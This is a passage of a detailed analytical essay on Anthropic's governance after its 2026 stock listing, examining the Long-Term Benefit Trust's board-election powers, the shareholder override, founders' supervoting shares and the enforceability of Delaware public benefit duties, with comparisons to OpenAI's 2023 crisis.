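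The Trust also seems to have a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for assessing the dangers of its models and choosing safeguards. A blog post by thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, lists powers to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive safety briefings. The post is a weak source for these details. If it is right, the trustees could learn about a danger from someone other than the chief executive, which OpenAI's board badly needed. None of the three powers would let the trustees hold back a model.

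When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the Trust's job as both choosing directors and advising the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI.

Anthropic can decline the trustees' advice, and it has become more explicit about this over time. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. That wording left room for exceptions, since a trustee could have argued that a reckless plan was not "ordinary" strategy. Popular AI reports that the listing documents go further and deny the trustees any authority over daily management or the setting of strategy. In practice the change may be small, because the trustees never had the legal power to give managers orders.

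### An empty seat and a tied board

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust had then chosen four of the seven directors. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had chosen earlier, stepped down in May. His seat was still empty when the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) listed the directors on 28 October, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced a replacement since.

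That leaves six directors. The Trust chose three of them, and the other three are the two Amodeis and Razavi. If the two groups disagree, the vote is three to three.

The pre-listing charter had a rule for ties. The chief executive could break them, provided that he was himself a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. It is unclear whether this rule survived the listing, and the answer makes a considerable difference:

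| Question before a board split three to three | If the chief executive can break ties | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive wants the board to approve a plan that the Trust's directors oppose | The plan passes | The plan fails |
| The Trust's directors want to stop something that the chief executive supports | Their motion fails | Their motion fails |
| The Trust's directors want to dismiss the chief executive | Their motion fails, because he has a conflict and cannot break the tie | Their motion fails |

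With the rule, the chief executive in effect has two votes, so his side has a majority of four to three on every question except those that concern him personally. A Trust that has filled only three of its seats therefore cannot block a proposal. Without the rule, each side can block the other. This strengthens the position of the Trust's directors only where Anthropic needs the board's approval to act. If the managers can act on their own authority, the Trust's directors have to pass a motion to stop them, and they don't have the votes.

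A tie is also enough for a chief executive to keep the job. The exception for conflicts of interest stops him from casting a deciding vote in his own favour, but if three directors vote to dismiss him and three vote against, he stays. If he stayed out of the meeting, the vote to dismiss him would pass by three to two, but it would be imprudent of the trustees to plan on that.

The trustees can end the deadlock by electing a fourth director. If the empty seat is the designated one, the nominating committee may have a say in whom they pick. Otherwise, nothing in the share structure prevents them from filling it. loops's remark that they "should really get on filling that vacant seat" is hard to dispute.

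The first weakness of OpenAI's board in 2023 was its make-up, and the make-up of Anthropic's board is only somewhat better. Anthropic's board currently has six members, as OpenAI's did, but it has one empty seat and two executives, while OpenAI's had three of each. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs its board, as Greg Brockman chaired OpenAI's. According to KSL, Anthropic has named Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as lead independent director, which gives the outside directors someone to organise them.

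When all six directors vote, a decision takes four votes. The Trust's three directors would need a vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis, much as OpenAI's three independent directors needed Ilya Sutskever's. Razavi isn't an employee, so she is less exposed to colleagues' anger than Sutskever was, but she is a partner in a firm that invests in Anthropic.

The empty seats at OpenAI, though, made the chief executive easier to dismiss, while the vacancy at Anthropic protects the chief executive because it takes a vote away from the people he did not choose. With the seventh seat filled, four directors elected by the trustees could outvote both executives and Razavi without help. OpenAI's outsiders could never do that in 2023. The Trust is designed to avoid this weakness, but the weakness remains while the seat is empty.

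### One step further from the chief executive

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, compares Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's boardroom crisis and asks who can say no when safety and commercial pressure conflict. In 2023, OpenAI's board could do so itself in an afternoon, while Anthropic's trustees have to elect directors to do it.

If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to do something dangerous, they would first have to persuade the directors they had already elected. They couldn't tell those directors how to vote, because directors must use their own judgement. If persuasion failed, the trustees could remove them and elect new ones, who would then have to learn enough about the problem to decide for themselves. The trustees are in roughly the position of an owner with 90% of the votes who wants a new chief executive and has to go through the board. Unlike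 that owner, they would also have to get past a committee and possibly several thousand employees for one of the four seats.

The trustees would also need replacements ready before they removed anybody. Suppose the Trust's three present directors refused to act and the trustees dismissed them all. The board would then consist of the Amodeis and Razavi. Removing directors weakens the Trust until it elects others, so the strength of its threat to remove them depends on having people willing to take over during a public dispute at a closely watched company.

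Some of this slowness is probably healthy. OpenAI's directors moved too fast to prepare their case. Trustees who must first convince several experienced directors, or recruit new ones, will have to prepare theirs, because sensible people would not join a board to dismiss its chief executive based on a one-sentence explanation. If the trustees' case is bad, one of the directors or candidates they approach is likely to tell them.

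But delay is harmful when the danger is urgent. A decision on whether to release a model may take only weeks, and if news got out that the trustees were approaching possible new directors, the company's managers would have time to rally employees and investors. Trustees who expected that might well decide not to act.

Replacing the board through elections may also become slower. KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have left and the founders' share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would then come up each year, so replacing a majority through elections alone would take two annual rounds. If the Trust kept its present right to remove directors between elections, it would not have to wait, and that right would be considerably more valuable than it is now.

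Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only when enough of them have left. This is too pessimistic about the Trust's voting power, because four Trust-elected directors could outvote the founders now if there were four of them. But the trustees' record supports the prediction, since they left a single seat empty for at least five months with no crisis to distract them.

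## Who can overrule the Trust

The override is a vote that can, without the trustees' consent, take away their power to choose directors. Before the listing, Anthropic's private shareholders held this vote, with a special role for the founders. Mowshowitz, who read the listing documents in October 2026, concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

A power to override the Trust might spare Anthropic a fight like OpenAI's in 2023, when employees who could not vote out the directors threatened to quit. It might also make the Trust useless if the people the trustees should restrain can remove the trustees for trying to restrain them.

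### The override as first designed

Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make a major change to the Trust. The trustees could agree on it with the shareholders. The trustees could also agree on it with Anthropic's directors, but only until they gained the right to elect most of the board, presumably because they would then have been bargaining with their own appointees. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could impose the change alone.

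The same amendment rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company, so someone who wanted to weaken the Trust had no easier document to target.

Anthropic wrote in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that it expected most changes to be made by agreement. The third route lets a large enough majority of shareholders make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and presented it as the answer to one of the hardest problems in the design. The Trust had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but it was also new, and companies rarely get something new right the first time. If every change had needed the trustees' consent, nobody could have fixed a mistake that suited the trustees. The majority that shareholders needed would grow as experience accumulated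 and the stakes rose.

The lawyers added a second reason for the override, that it protects shareholders from the trustees. In the long run the two reasons conflict. A company that only wanted room to experiment could abolish the override once the Trust had proved itself, but investors most want protection when the trustees are most powerful. A threshold that rises but never reaches 100% gives both the company and its investors part of what they want.

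### What the old charter required

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave any figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, found some in June 2024 by getting Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. He quoted the clause in his post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

Shareholders could amend the charter's provisions on the Trust by either of two routes. One counted the votes of three groups separately: the founders, the 2021 Series A investors, and the other investors with voting preferred stock (preferred stock is the kind that investors in private companies usually buy). The other counted everyone's votes together. Neither counted Class T stock or non-voting preferred stock.

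| Period | Route 1: all three groups agree | Route 2: one count of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares | 85% |

According to a clause quoted in a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage of the Trust's growth would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising date came first. Stein-Perlman read the charter as giving the Trust its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November, which supports the dates in the Longterm Wiki. The thresholds rose a year later, so the right to elect a majority of the board had only the weaker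 protection for its first twelve months. The trustees did not fully use that right until April 2026, after the higher thresholds had taken effect.

The first route was easier than the word "supermajority" suggests. In an invented example, suppose the founders had 20 of every 100 votes, the Series A investors 10, the other preferred shareholders 40 and everyone else, mostly employees, 30. Before November 2025, bare majorities in the first three groups would have come to just over 35 votes. After that date, the group route would have taken 50. Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic meant this clause by "sufficiently large supermajorities", its description was "odd and misleading", but he allowed that it might have meant the trust agreement instead.

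The clause protected the Trust better than the percentages alone suggest, for two other reasons. Both routes measured support against all the relevant shares in existence, so not voting had the same effect as voting to leave the Trust alone. And without the founders, investors could not use the group route and needed 75%, later 85%, of all votes.

Amending these parts of the charter also required the approval of three-quarters of the board, which meant four directors on a board of five. While the Trust had elected only one director, the other four could pass an amendment without that director's vote, but any two directors could block it. On a full board of seven, an amendment would need six votes, so any two of the Trust's four directors could block it.

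The charter also protected the Class T stock itself. Stein-Perlman read the charter to mean that the stock would exist until the trustees agreed to convert it, and that Anthropic could not strip its holder of power in the meantime, which seemed to him too strong to be right. But loops came to much the same conclusion from the charter of September 2026, which required the trustees' consent as well as large majorities of several share classes to convert the stock. Nothing else in the document let shareholders override the Trust, so the override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

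If loops is right, 75% and 85% are a reasonable guess at the override's threshold, because the lawyers had written that all the documents used the same process, but this is still only a guess. The protection on the Class T stock is also less reassuring than it looks, because shareholders who can rewrite the trust agreement could leave the stock alone and change who the trustees are, or what the trustees may do with it.

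### Stein-Perlman's doubts

Stein-Perlman wrote the AI Lab Watch essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* before he had seen the charter. He complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. The shareholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish the Trust, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how large a majority they needed. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to reach that majority fairly easily.

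He also pointed out that the shareholders might never need to vote, because trustees who know they can lose their powers may avoid provoking a vote. This is the best part of his argument. It makes the Trust's record hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether trustees who have never opposed the shareholders had no need to or were afraid to.

He accepted that somebody might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, or simply to keep investors happy. He wanted Anthropic to publish the terms, and suspected that it had withheld them because they would look bad.

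One reader replied that few boards are very effective, and that people should expect any such arrangement to be mediocre until they see a good deal of evidence otherwise. Another asked whether the first meant "ineffective by design" or "ineffective in practice". A low threshold for overriding the Trust would be a design flaw, while trustees failing to use strong powers would be a problem in practice that no charter clause could fix.

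Stein-Perlman found nothing alarming in the charter, which he called a small positive update. He had also worried that a provision letting the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust could be used to subvert it. Someone told him that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break their own rules. He couldn't work out from public information who held how many votes, but he learned enough to write, tentatively, that the threshold now seemed "super reasonable".

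The charter required Anthropic to notify the trustees five calendar days before it sold or transferred stock with half or more of the total voting power, so that they could intervene. He would have preferred the duty to start at 2%, because under the 50% rule Anthropic could have sold 49% of the votes to a single buyer without telling the trustees, and that buyer would be well on the way to an override. Five days is also very little time to find a lawyer, let alone a new director.

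### The founders' share

The new charter caps all the Class A stock together at 49.9% of the general vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share, held by the Founder LLC, has the rest. The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic can issue any amount of new Class A stock without reducing the founders' percentage of the vote.

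Founders who want to keep control after selling most of a company often give themselves shares with extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Anthropic's founders need to own unusually little of the company to keep control. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, and they could give away much more and still control the general vote.

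The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which also carry votes. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so the founders' combined Class A shares come to roughly 10%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

The general vote fills three board seats and decides most other questions that go to shareholders. If the founders agree, they win that vote. According to the listing documents, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

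The exception is when most of the founders still in the Founder LLC cannot agree on how to use their share. Its votes are then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, the founders' share adds 30.06 percentage points in favour and 20.04 against, so the total is 60 to 40, just as it would be if the founders' share did not exist. This is a sensible way to resolve a deadlock, but it also means that investors have the most influence when the founders cannot agree.

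The share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, it keeps its full voting power even as founders leave. Four members must agree when there are seven, but only two would have to agree if there were three, and those two would control 50.1% of the general vote in what may be one of the world's largest companies.

After that, Class A shareholders will hold the entire general vote, and the board will divide into the three groups with staggered terms. Companies once used such terms mainly to fend off hostile takeovers, KSL notes, though most large American ones have since returned to annual elections for every director. A buyer of most of Anthropic's Class A stock would have to wait for the terms to expire before replacing all the directors that shareholders elect, and would then have three of the seven seats. The staggered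 terms add little protection against a takeover as long as the Trust elects the other four directors, but they would matter far more if the Trust were gone.

The Trust's Class T stock has no expiry date, but the listing documents provide for a future without it, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

### Who can end the Trust now

Mowshowitz is a commentator, not a company lawyer, but his conclusion about the founders and employees fits the share classes. Anthropic gave Class E, the employees' stock, a vote on only a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Anthropic would have little reason to create a class of stock with no financial value and hardly any votes unless it wanted employees' consent for a few very important decisions. It already has employees arbitrate in one case, the vote on the Trust's designated director.

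Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but they would have no vote on a proposal to take away the Trust's right to elect directors, because their stock is Class N. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%. (Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which presumably uses another measure.) The founders own about a tenth of the company and start with at least 50.1% of the general vote.

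The number of other votes the founders would need depends on the threshold. The table shows what they would need in the general vote at three thresholds, two of them taken from the old charter for illustration. For simplicity, it treats the founders' own Class A shares like anyone else's.

| Votes needed to pass | Founders in favour | Founders against | Founders deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | No other Class A votes | Cannot pass | More than 50% of Class A votes |
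| 75% | About 50% of Class A votes | Cannot pass | 75% of Class A votes |
| 85% | About 70% of Class A votes | Cannot pass | 85% of Class A votes |

The founders have a veto at every level. If every public investor voted against the Trust, they would still reach only 49.9%. If a simple majority is enough, the founders can win the general vote alone, and the employees are the only real obstacle.

Stein-Perlman's original fear, that Amazon and Google might vote the Trust away, no longer applies. Their shares usually convert to Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but while the founders' share exists, such sales would only divide the same 49.9% among more voters. Investors as a group have lost the power that the lawyers once gave as a reason for the override, so Anthropic's trustees are safer from public shareholders than they were from private investors.

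The trustees are less safe from the people who run the company. The chief executive and the president are two of the seven founders. To use the override, the founders now need the agreement of people who work for them, whereas before the listing they needed the agreement of investors, who had no particular reason to take their side in a quarrel.

Employees would not necessarily approve every attempt to overrule the Trust. Many of them joined Anthropic because it promised to take the dangers of AI seriously, and they might well refuse if the founders tried to abolish the Trust in order to release a risky model. A secret ballot would make refusing easier. At OpenAI, some people signed the public letter supporting Altman because they were afraid. Still, employees at technology companies often own shares, so the trustees' most expensive decisions would cost them money.

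The founders' veto will last only as long as their share. If the override depends on the general vote, control of it will pass to Class A investors when that share lapses, including anyone who has bought stock from Amazon and Google by then. The Trust would again answer to investors, who this time could include any member of the public with a brokerage account.

### Fried and Reiter's case for a kill switch

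Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the override a "kill switch" and think it is the best part of Anthropic's design. They wrote in May 2026, when private shareholders still held the vote. Gioino, who interviewed Fried, describes a version of the override that would end the Trust and also remove the directors it had chosen.

Fried and Reiter begin with a conflict that OpenAI and Anthropic share. Each company raises billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, then lets a few people decide how much of that profit to give up for humanity's sake. These mission guardians also choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter think that guardians whom nobody can remove will eventually do something that hurts both the investors and the mission.

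Their main evidence apart from OpenAI is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. The directors could overrule Unilever on matters concerning that mission, and picked their own replacements. For about twenty years, any quarrels stayed private.

In 2021 the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, but the directors went ahead. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of their holdings, Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week, and its market value dropped by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the permanent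 right to sell Ben & Jerry's in the places where the directors had wanted sales to stop. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the group.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. A kill switch would prevent it by making the guardians cautious. If the investors really dislike a plan, Fried told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off". The guardians would still have some influence, but only within limits.

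Both cases show that directors can lose badly even when nobody has a formal right to overrule them. Unilever got its way despite its contract with Ben & Jerry's directors, and Altman got his job back at OpenAI even though the directors had the votes to remove him. An override therefore takes less power from the trustees than it seems to, because they could lose even without one.

The Ben & Jerry's story is weaker evidence that an override would help the mission. If Unilever could have removed the directors, and they had dropped the idea for that reason, the ice cream would have stayed on sale in Israel, as it did anyway. Unilever's shareholders would have been much better off, and the directors would have kept their influence for later disputes, but the directors would not have got what they wanted. It is also hard to tell from the story how much the dispute cost, because Unilever sells hundreds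 of brands and some of its losses in those months had nothing to do with ice cream.

Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors, and Anthropic is the third. Fried concedes that Anthropic's arrangement is untested and thinks that others may copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years. He also expects it to "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, since managers and investors have to win over the Trust or its directors as well as each other. Sutskever and Murati, who both saw mission guardians at work up close at OpenAI, left and started companies without any.

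### Whether removable trustees can still say no

Fried and Stein-Perlman both expect trustees who fear the override to back down. Fried considers this a virtue, but Stein-Perlman considers it the problem, because trustees who always back down can act only with the permission of the people they are supposed to check.

The override is most dangerous to the Trust in extreme events, when the world would most need the trustees to hold firm. Anthropic wanted them to concentrate on such events. Delaying a dangerous model, for example, might cost shareholders tens of billions of dollars, and they would be more united against the trustees than at any other time. The override hardly matters for small decisions, because nobody will organise a huge vote over one.

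A high threshold weakens this objection without removing it. Under an 85% rule, the trustees could go against the wishes of 80% of the voters without being overruled, because they would need only a little over 15% to support them or not vote. If a model really looked catastrophic, some shareholders would presumably support the trustees because they would be in danger too. Trustees who could not persuade even that many should consider whether they were wrong.

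The trustees might be right about a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it, because the evidence may be confidential or dangerous to publish. Managers could tell shareholders exactly what a delay would cost, while the trustees could offer only a warning. OpenAI's directors lost their argument partly because they would not say what they knew. Trustees in a similar dispute might have better reasons for silence and still lose the shareholder vote.

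Part of Fried and Reiter's argument also no longer applies after the listing. The kill switch they described was good for investors because investors held it. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees now hold it, and they may or may not use it in the investors' interest. Gioino's headline in June described Anthropic's mission as one that "Wall Street can veto", but Wall Street had lost that power by November.

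This probably helps the mission in some disputes and hurts it in others. If the trustees want to slow down and the founders agree, investors cannot end the Trust. If the founders want to go faster than the trustees think safe, the trustees face opponents who hold a majority of the general vote and know the whole staff. Anthropic describes the founders in its listing documents as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the Trust gives little protection if the founders' judgement fails, because it depends on that judgement.

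### A vote instead of a threat

OpenAI had no procedure that could end the 2023 crisis. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review (2025), says that Microsoft and a workforce OpenAI could not replace brought Altman back.

Anthropic's founders and employees can now vote to override the Trust if they object to something it has done. The rules specify how much opposition is needed to defeat the trustees. A vote could also show that the trustees have more support than their most vocal critics suggest. OpenAI's directors had no such vote and could only watch the number of signatures on a protest letter grow.

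Amazon and Google, which invest in and supply Anthropic as Microsoft did OpenAI, have no vote. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing and payments that their shares do not give them, though this is not evidence that any of them has used those rights as pressure. If Amazon or Google badly wanted to stop the trustees, the override would give them no lawful way to do it, and they would have the same reason to bargain with threats as Microsoft had in 2023.

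The override may also be too slow to prevent threats from employees. Shareholder votes at listed companies normally take weeks to arrange, and OpenAI's board gave in after five days. Staff who could win a later vote might still threaten to resign immediately, especially if a competitor had offered them all jobs. However, they would have less need to carry out the threat, and people on neither side could reasonably ask them to wait for the vote.

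Even if everyone did wait, the outcome might be the same as at OpenAI, where founders and employees were on the winning side. On Mowshowitz's reading, they are also the two groups that can overrule Anthropic's Trust. In the same dispute, Anthropic's trustees would probably lose more slowly and with less damage to the company, and everyone would know in advance which votes could defeat them.

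## What the public benefit duties require and who can enforce them

The trustees choose directors but can't give them orders. Delaware law determines what the directors owe and to whom. Only a few people have the right to sue Anthropic's board for neglecting its duties, and they would have a hard time winning.

### A duty to balance

Anthropic's prospectus states the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's general company law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*) require its directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects. The law sets no weights or order of priority. This duty has applied to Anthropic's directors since they began work in 2021, and the listing did not change it.

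Section 365 also contains a safe harbour, which protects directors who make a reasonable attempt to meet their duty. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if some sensible person could have approved the decision.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that should bring in $2 billion a month. (The figure is invented, but Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.) In the last round of tests, the model gives a few answers that might help someone build a weapon, and the testers disagree about how serious this is. The board reads their report, hears both sides and delays the release by three months, which costs $6 billion. The law permits the directors to give up some of the shareholders' money in this way for the sake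 of the public and the company's purpose.

The law would also permit the board to read the same report, hear the same people and release the model at once with extra monitoring. The directors could cite the revenue, the customers waiting for the model, and even the mission. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who believes this can defend almost any profitable release as a contribution to safety. The stated purpose supports either decision, because it includes both developing AI and making it "responsible".

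A director who voted without looking at the report would not be informed, and one who secretly owned a large stake in a competitor would not be disinterested, so neither would have the law's protection. Owning Anthropic shares does not by itself count as a conflict. Dario and Daniela Amodei each hold shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and either could vote for a release that made those shares more valuable and still keep the protection.

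### The first test of the safe harbour in a sale

The Delaware Court of Chancery has shown how hard this protection is to overcome. Its ruling of 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), was its first on how the balancing duty applies when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands.

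MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had run short of money. Two of its lenders offered new financing on terms that could leave them with 85% of the company. A committee of independent directors accepted without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the committee's adviser had not seriously looked for a better deal.

The court dismissed the case. The shareholders had to show that the safe harbour did not apply, and they had already conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they needed facts suggesting that it had unreasonably failed to learn about all three interests, but they had complained only about the price. To show that nobody sensible would have approved the deal, they needed to prove waste, the legal term for a bargain so one-sided that no reasonable person would make it, but they did not try to.

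An investor who objected to the three-month delay would therefore not win by proving that the board had underestimated the lost revenue. A shareholder who thought the release reckless would face the same obstacle. Taken literally, the ruling would make it hard to challenge a board as uninformed if it had studied its revenue forecasts carefully but never opened the safety report. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, and a later court may well read the rule more sensibly.

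When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, its board must generally seek the best price. The court held that this duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, though it left open whether judges should scrutinise such sales more closely than other decisions. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the ordinary duty with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duties. Under the ruling, Anthropic's directors could turn down a very rich buyer they didn't trust with the technology.

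### Who can sue the directors

Under Section 367, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balancing duty. At an unlisted company, the people suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth $19.3 billion, so before the listing hardly anyone except Amazon, Google and a few other large investors could have qualified alone.

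For a listed company, the minimum holding is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million was 24,097 shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, so a 2% holding would be worth about $30 billion, roughly 15,000 times the $2 million minimum. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so a hundred people with 241 shares each would have met the minimum.

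This group is much larger than the one that can outvote the founders. The minimum is based on shares owned, including nonvoting shares, so Amazon and Google can sue even though they can't vote in elections. Any employee with enough Class A stock can also sue. A safety researcher who joined early might well be one of the people best placed to bring a case, because they would have both the shares and some idea of what happened.

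Section 367 leaves in place the other conditions for suing on a company's behalf, including that the shareholder must generally have owned shares when the board made the decision being challenged. A campaign group that bought $2 million of stock the day after a reckless release would therefore generally be unable to sue over that release.

The trustees probably can't sue under this rule. The Trust owns one share out of roughly 18 billion, and that share is unlikely to have a market value of $2 million because it has no claim on profits and only the Trust may hold it. The trustees have no stake of their own to add. They can remove the directors they elected, which is usually more effective than a lawsuit, but they can't challenge the founders' directors in court for neglecting the mission.

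The public has even less power to enforce these duties, although the company's purpose includes benefiting humanity. Under Section 365, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If criminals used a new Claude model to shut down a town's water supply, the town might have a claim under other laws, but it could not sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance the town's interests properly.

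Even a shareholder who won would be unlikely to make the directors pay damages. Companies can protect directors from personal liability for honest mistakes, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A successful case might still stop or reverse a decision. That would matter more if the decision were to release a dangerous model, but only if the court acted before the release.

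These limits don't apply to investors who think a prospectus misled them. They can sue under federal securities law without owning 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's listing documents played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, the first expensive delay could lead investors to sue, saying they had not been warned. Anthropic would presumably reply that it had disclosed its duty to the public on the first page.

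Potential plaintiffs also depend on the board for evidence. Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The directors choose the objectives and the standards for measuring success, then assess the company against them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the legal minimum, since it is public, will appear every year and includes comments from the Trust. But there is no agreed way to measure the long-term benefit of humanity, and Anthropic still chooses its own standards, which experts told ABC News gives it wide leeway.

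### Who can enforce the trust agreement

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust like Anthropic's has no beneficiaries, so Delaware law allows the document that creates the trust to name someone else to enforce it.

Anthropic's trust agreement let the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce its terms, which had worried Stein-Perlman. Morley and colleagues did not say how much stock those shareholders needed or how long they had to hold it. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed the agreement publicly on 26 October 2026, so investors can now read the terms. Coverage of the listing has focused on votes, and nothing in it suggests that the company gave the public a right to enforce the terms.

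The choice of enforcers makes sense if the main worry is trustees who do too much. If they tried to use their powers for a private political cause, the company could take them to court. Trustees who do too little are a bigger problem. If they left a board seat empty for years, the company or its large shareholders could sue, but the chief executive benefits from the vacancy, and many large shareholders would be happy with a Trust that left the business alone. Members of the public have the best reason to sue over an inactive Trust, but they have no right to.

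The trustees' duty is also broader than protecting humanity from AI. Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees must see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and a commitment to the people it affects. The trustees must take profit into account even though they have no financial stake. If they took no action for a year, they could say that the balance among these aims looked about right, and a court would find it difficult to disagree.

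### Changing the purpose

A stated purpose would protect little if the company could easily rewrite it. Delaware's present law on public benefit corporations requires no special vote to change that purpose. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required an ordinary company to get the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a public benefit corporation, but the legislature has since removed that rule.

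That leaves the general rule for charters, under which the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the votes approves it. A company can set stricter requirements, and Anthropic's employees may get a vote if the purpose is among the few matters their Class E stock covers. But if only the general rule applied, the founders' votes alone could form the shareholder majority, and the board would be the only real obstacle to changing the purpose.

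If all seven board seats were filled, the Trust's four directors could refuse to propose the change. While one seat is empty, the Trust's three directors can block the change only if the chief executive has lost his power to break ties. The trustees have no vote on the change.

Anthropic has planned for the company to keep its purpose even if the Trust loses its stock. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This offers some protection, but the new holder would choose most of the directors, and only shareholders could sue them.

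### What state officials can do about OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors ran a charity and owed their duty to its mission. The charity's commercial interests came explicitly second, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that priority. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

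A state attorney general could enforce the OpenAI nonprofit's duty to humanity. The accounts of the five days after Altman's dismissal do not mention one playing any part, which is not surprising, since the crisis was over before an official could have read the relevant documents.

The attorneys general had far more effect on OpenAI's restructuring, which moved more slowly. OpenAI originally proposed a plan that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 that lasted more than a year, and she hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI changed the plan to leave the charity in control.

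OpenAI Group, the business that emerged, is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, so its directors have the same three interests to balance. However, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' finances, on safety and security issues. The Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission in writing and give the attorney general at least 21 days' advance notice. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense, and his office meets with senior managers every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement, and neither side can end it alone.

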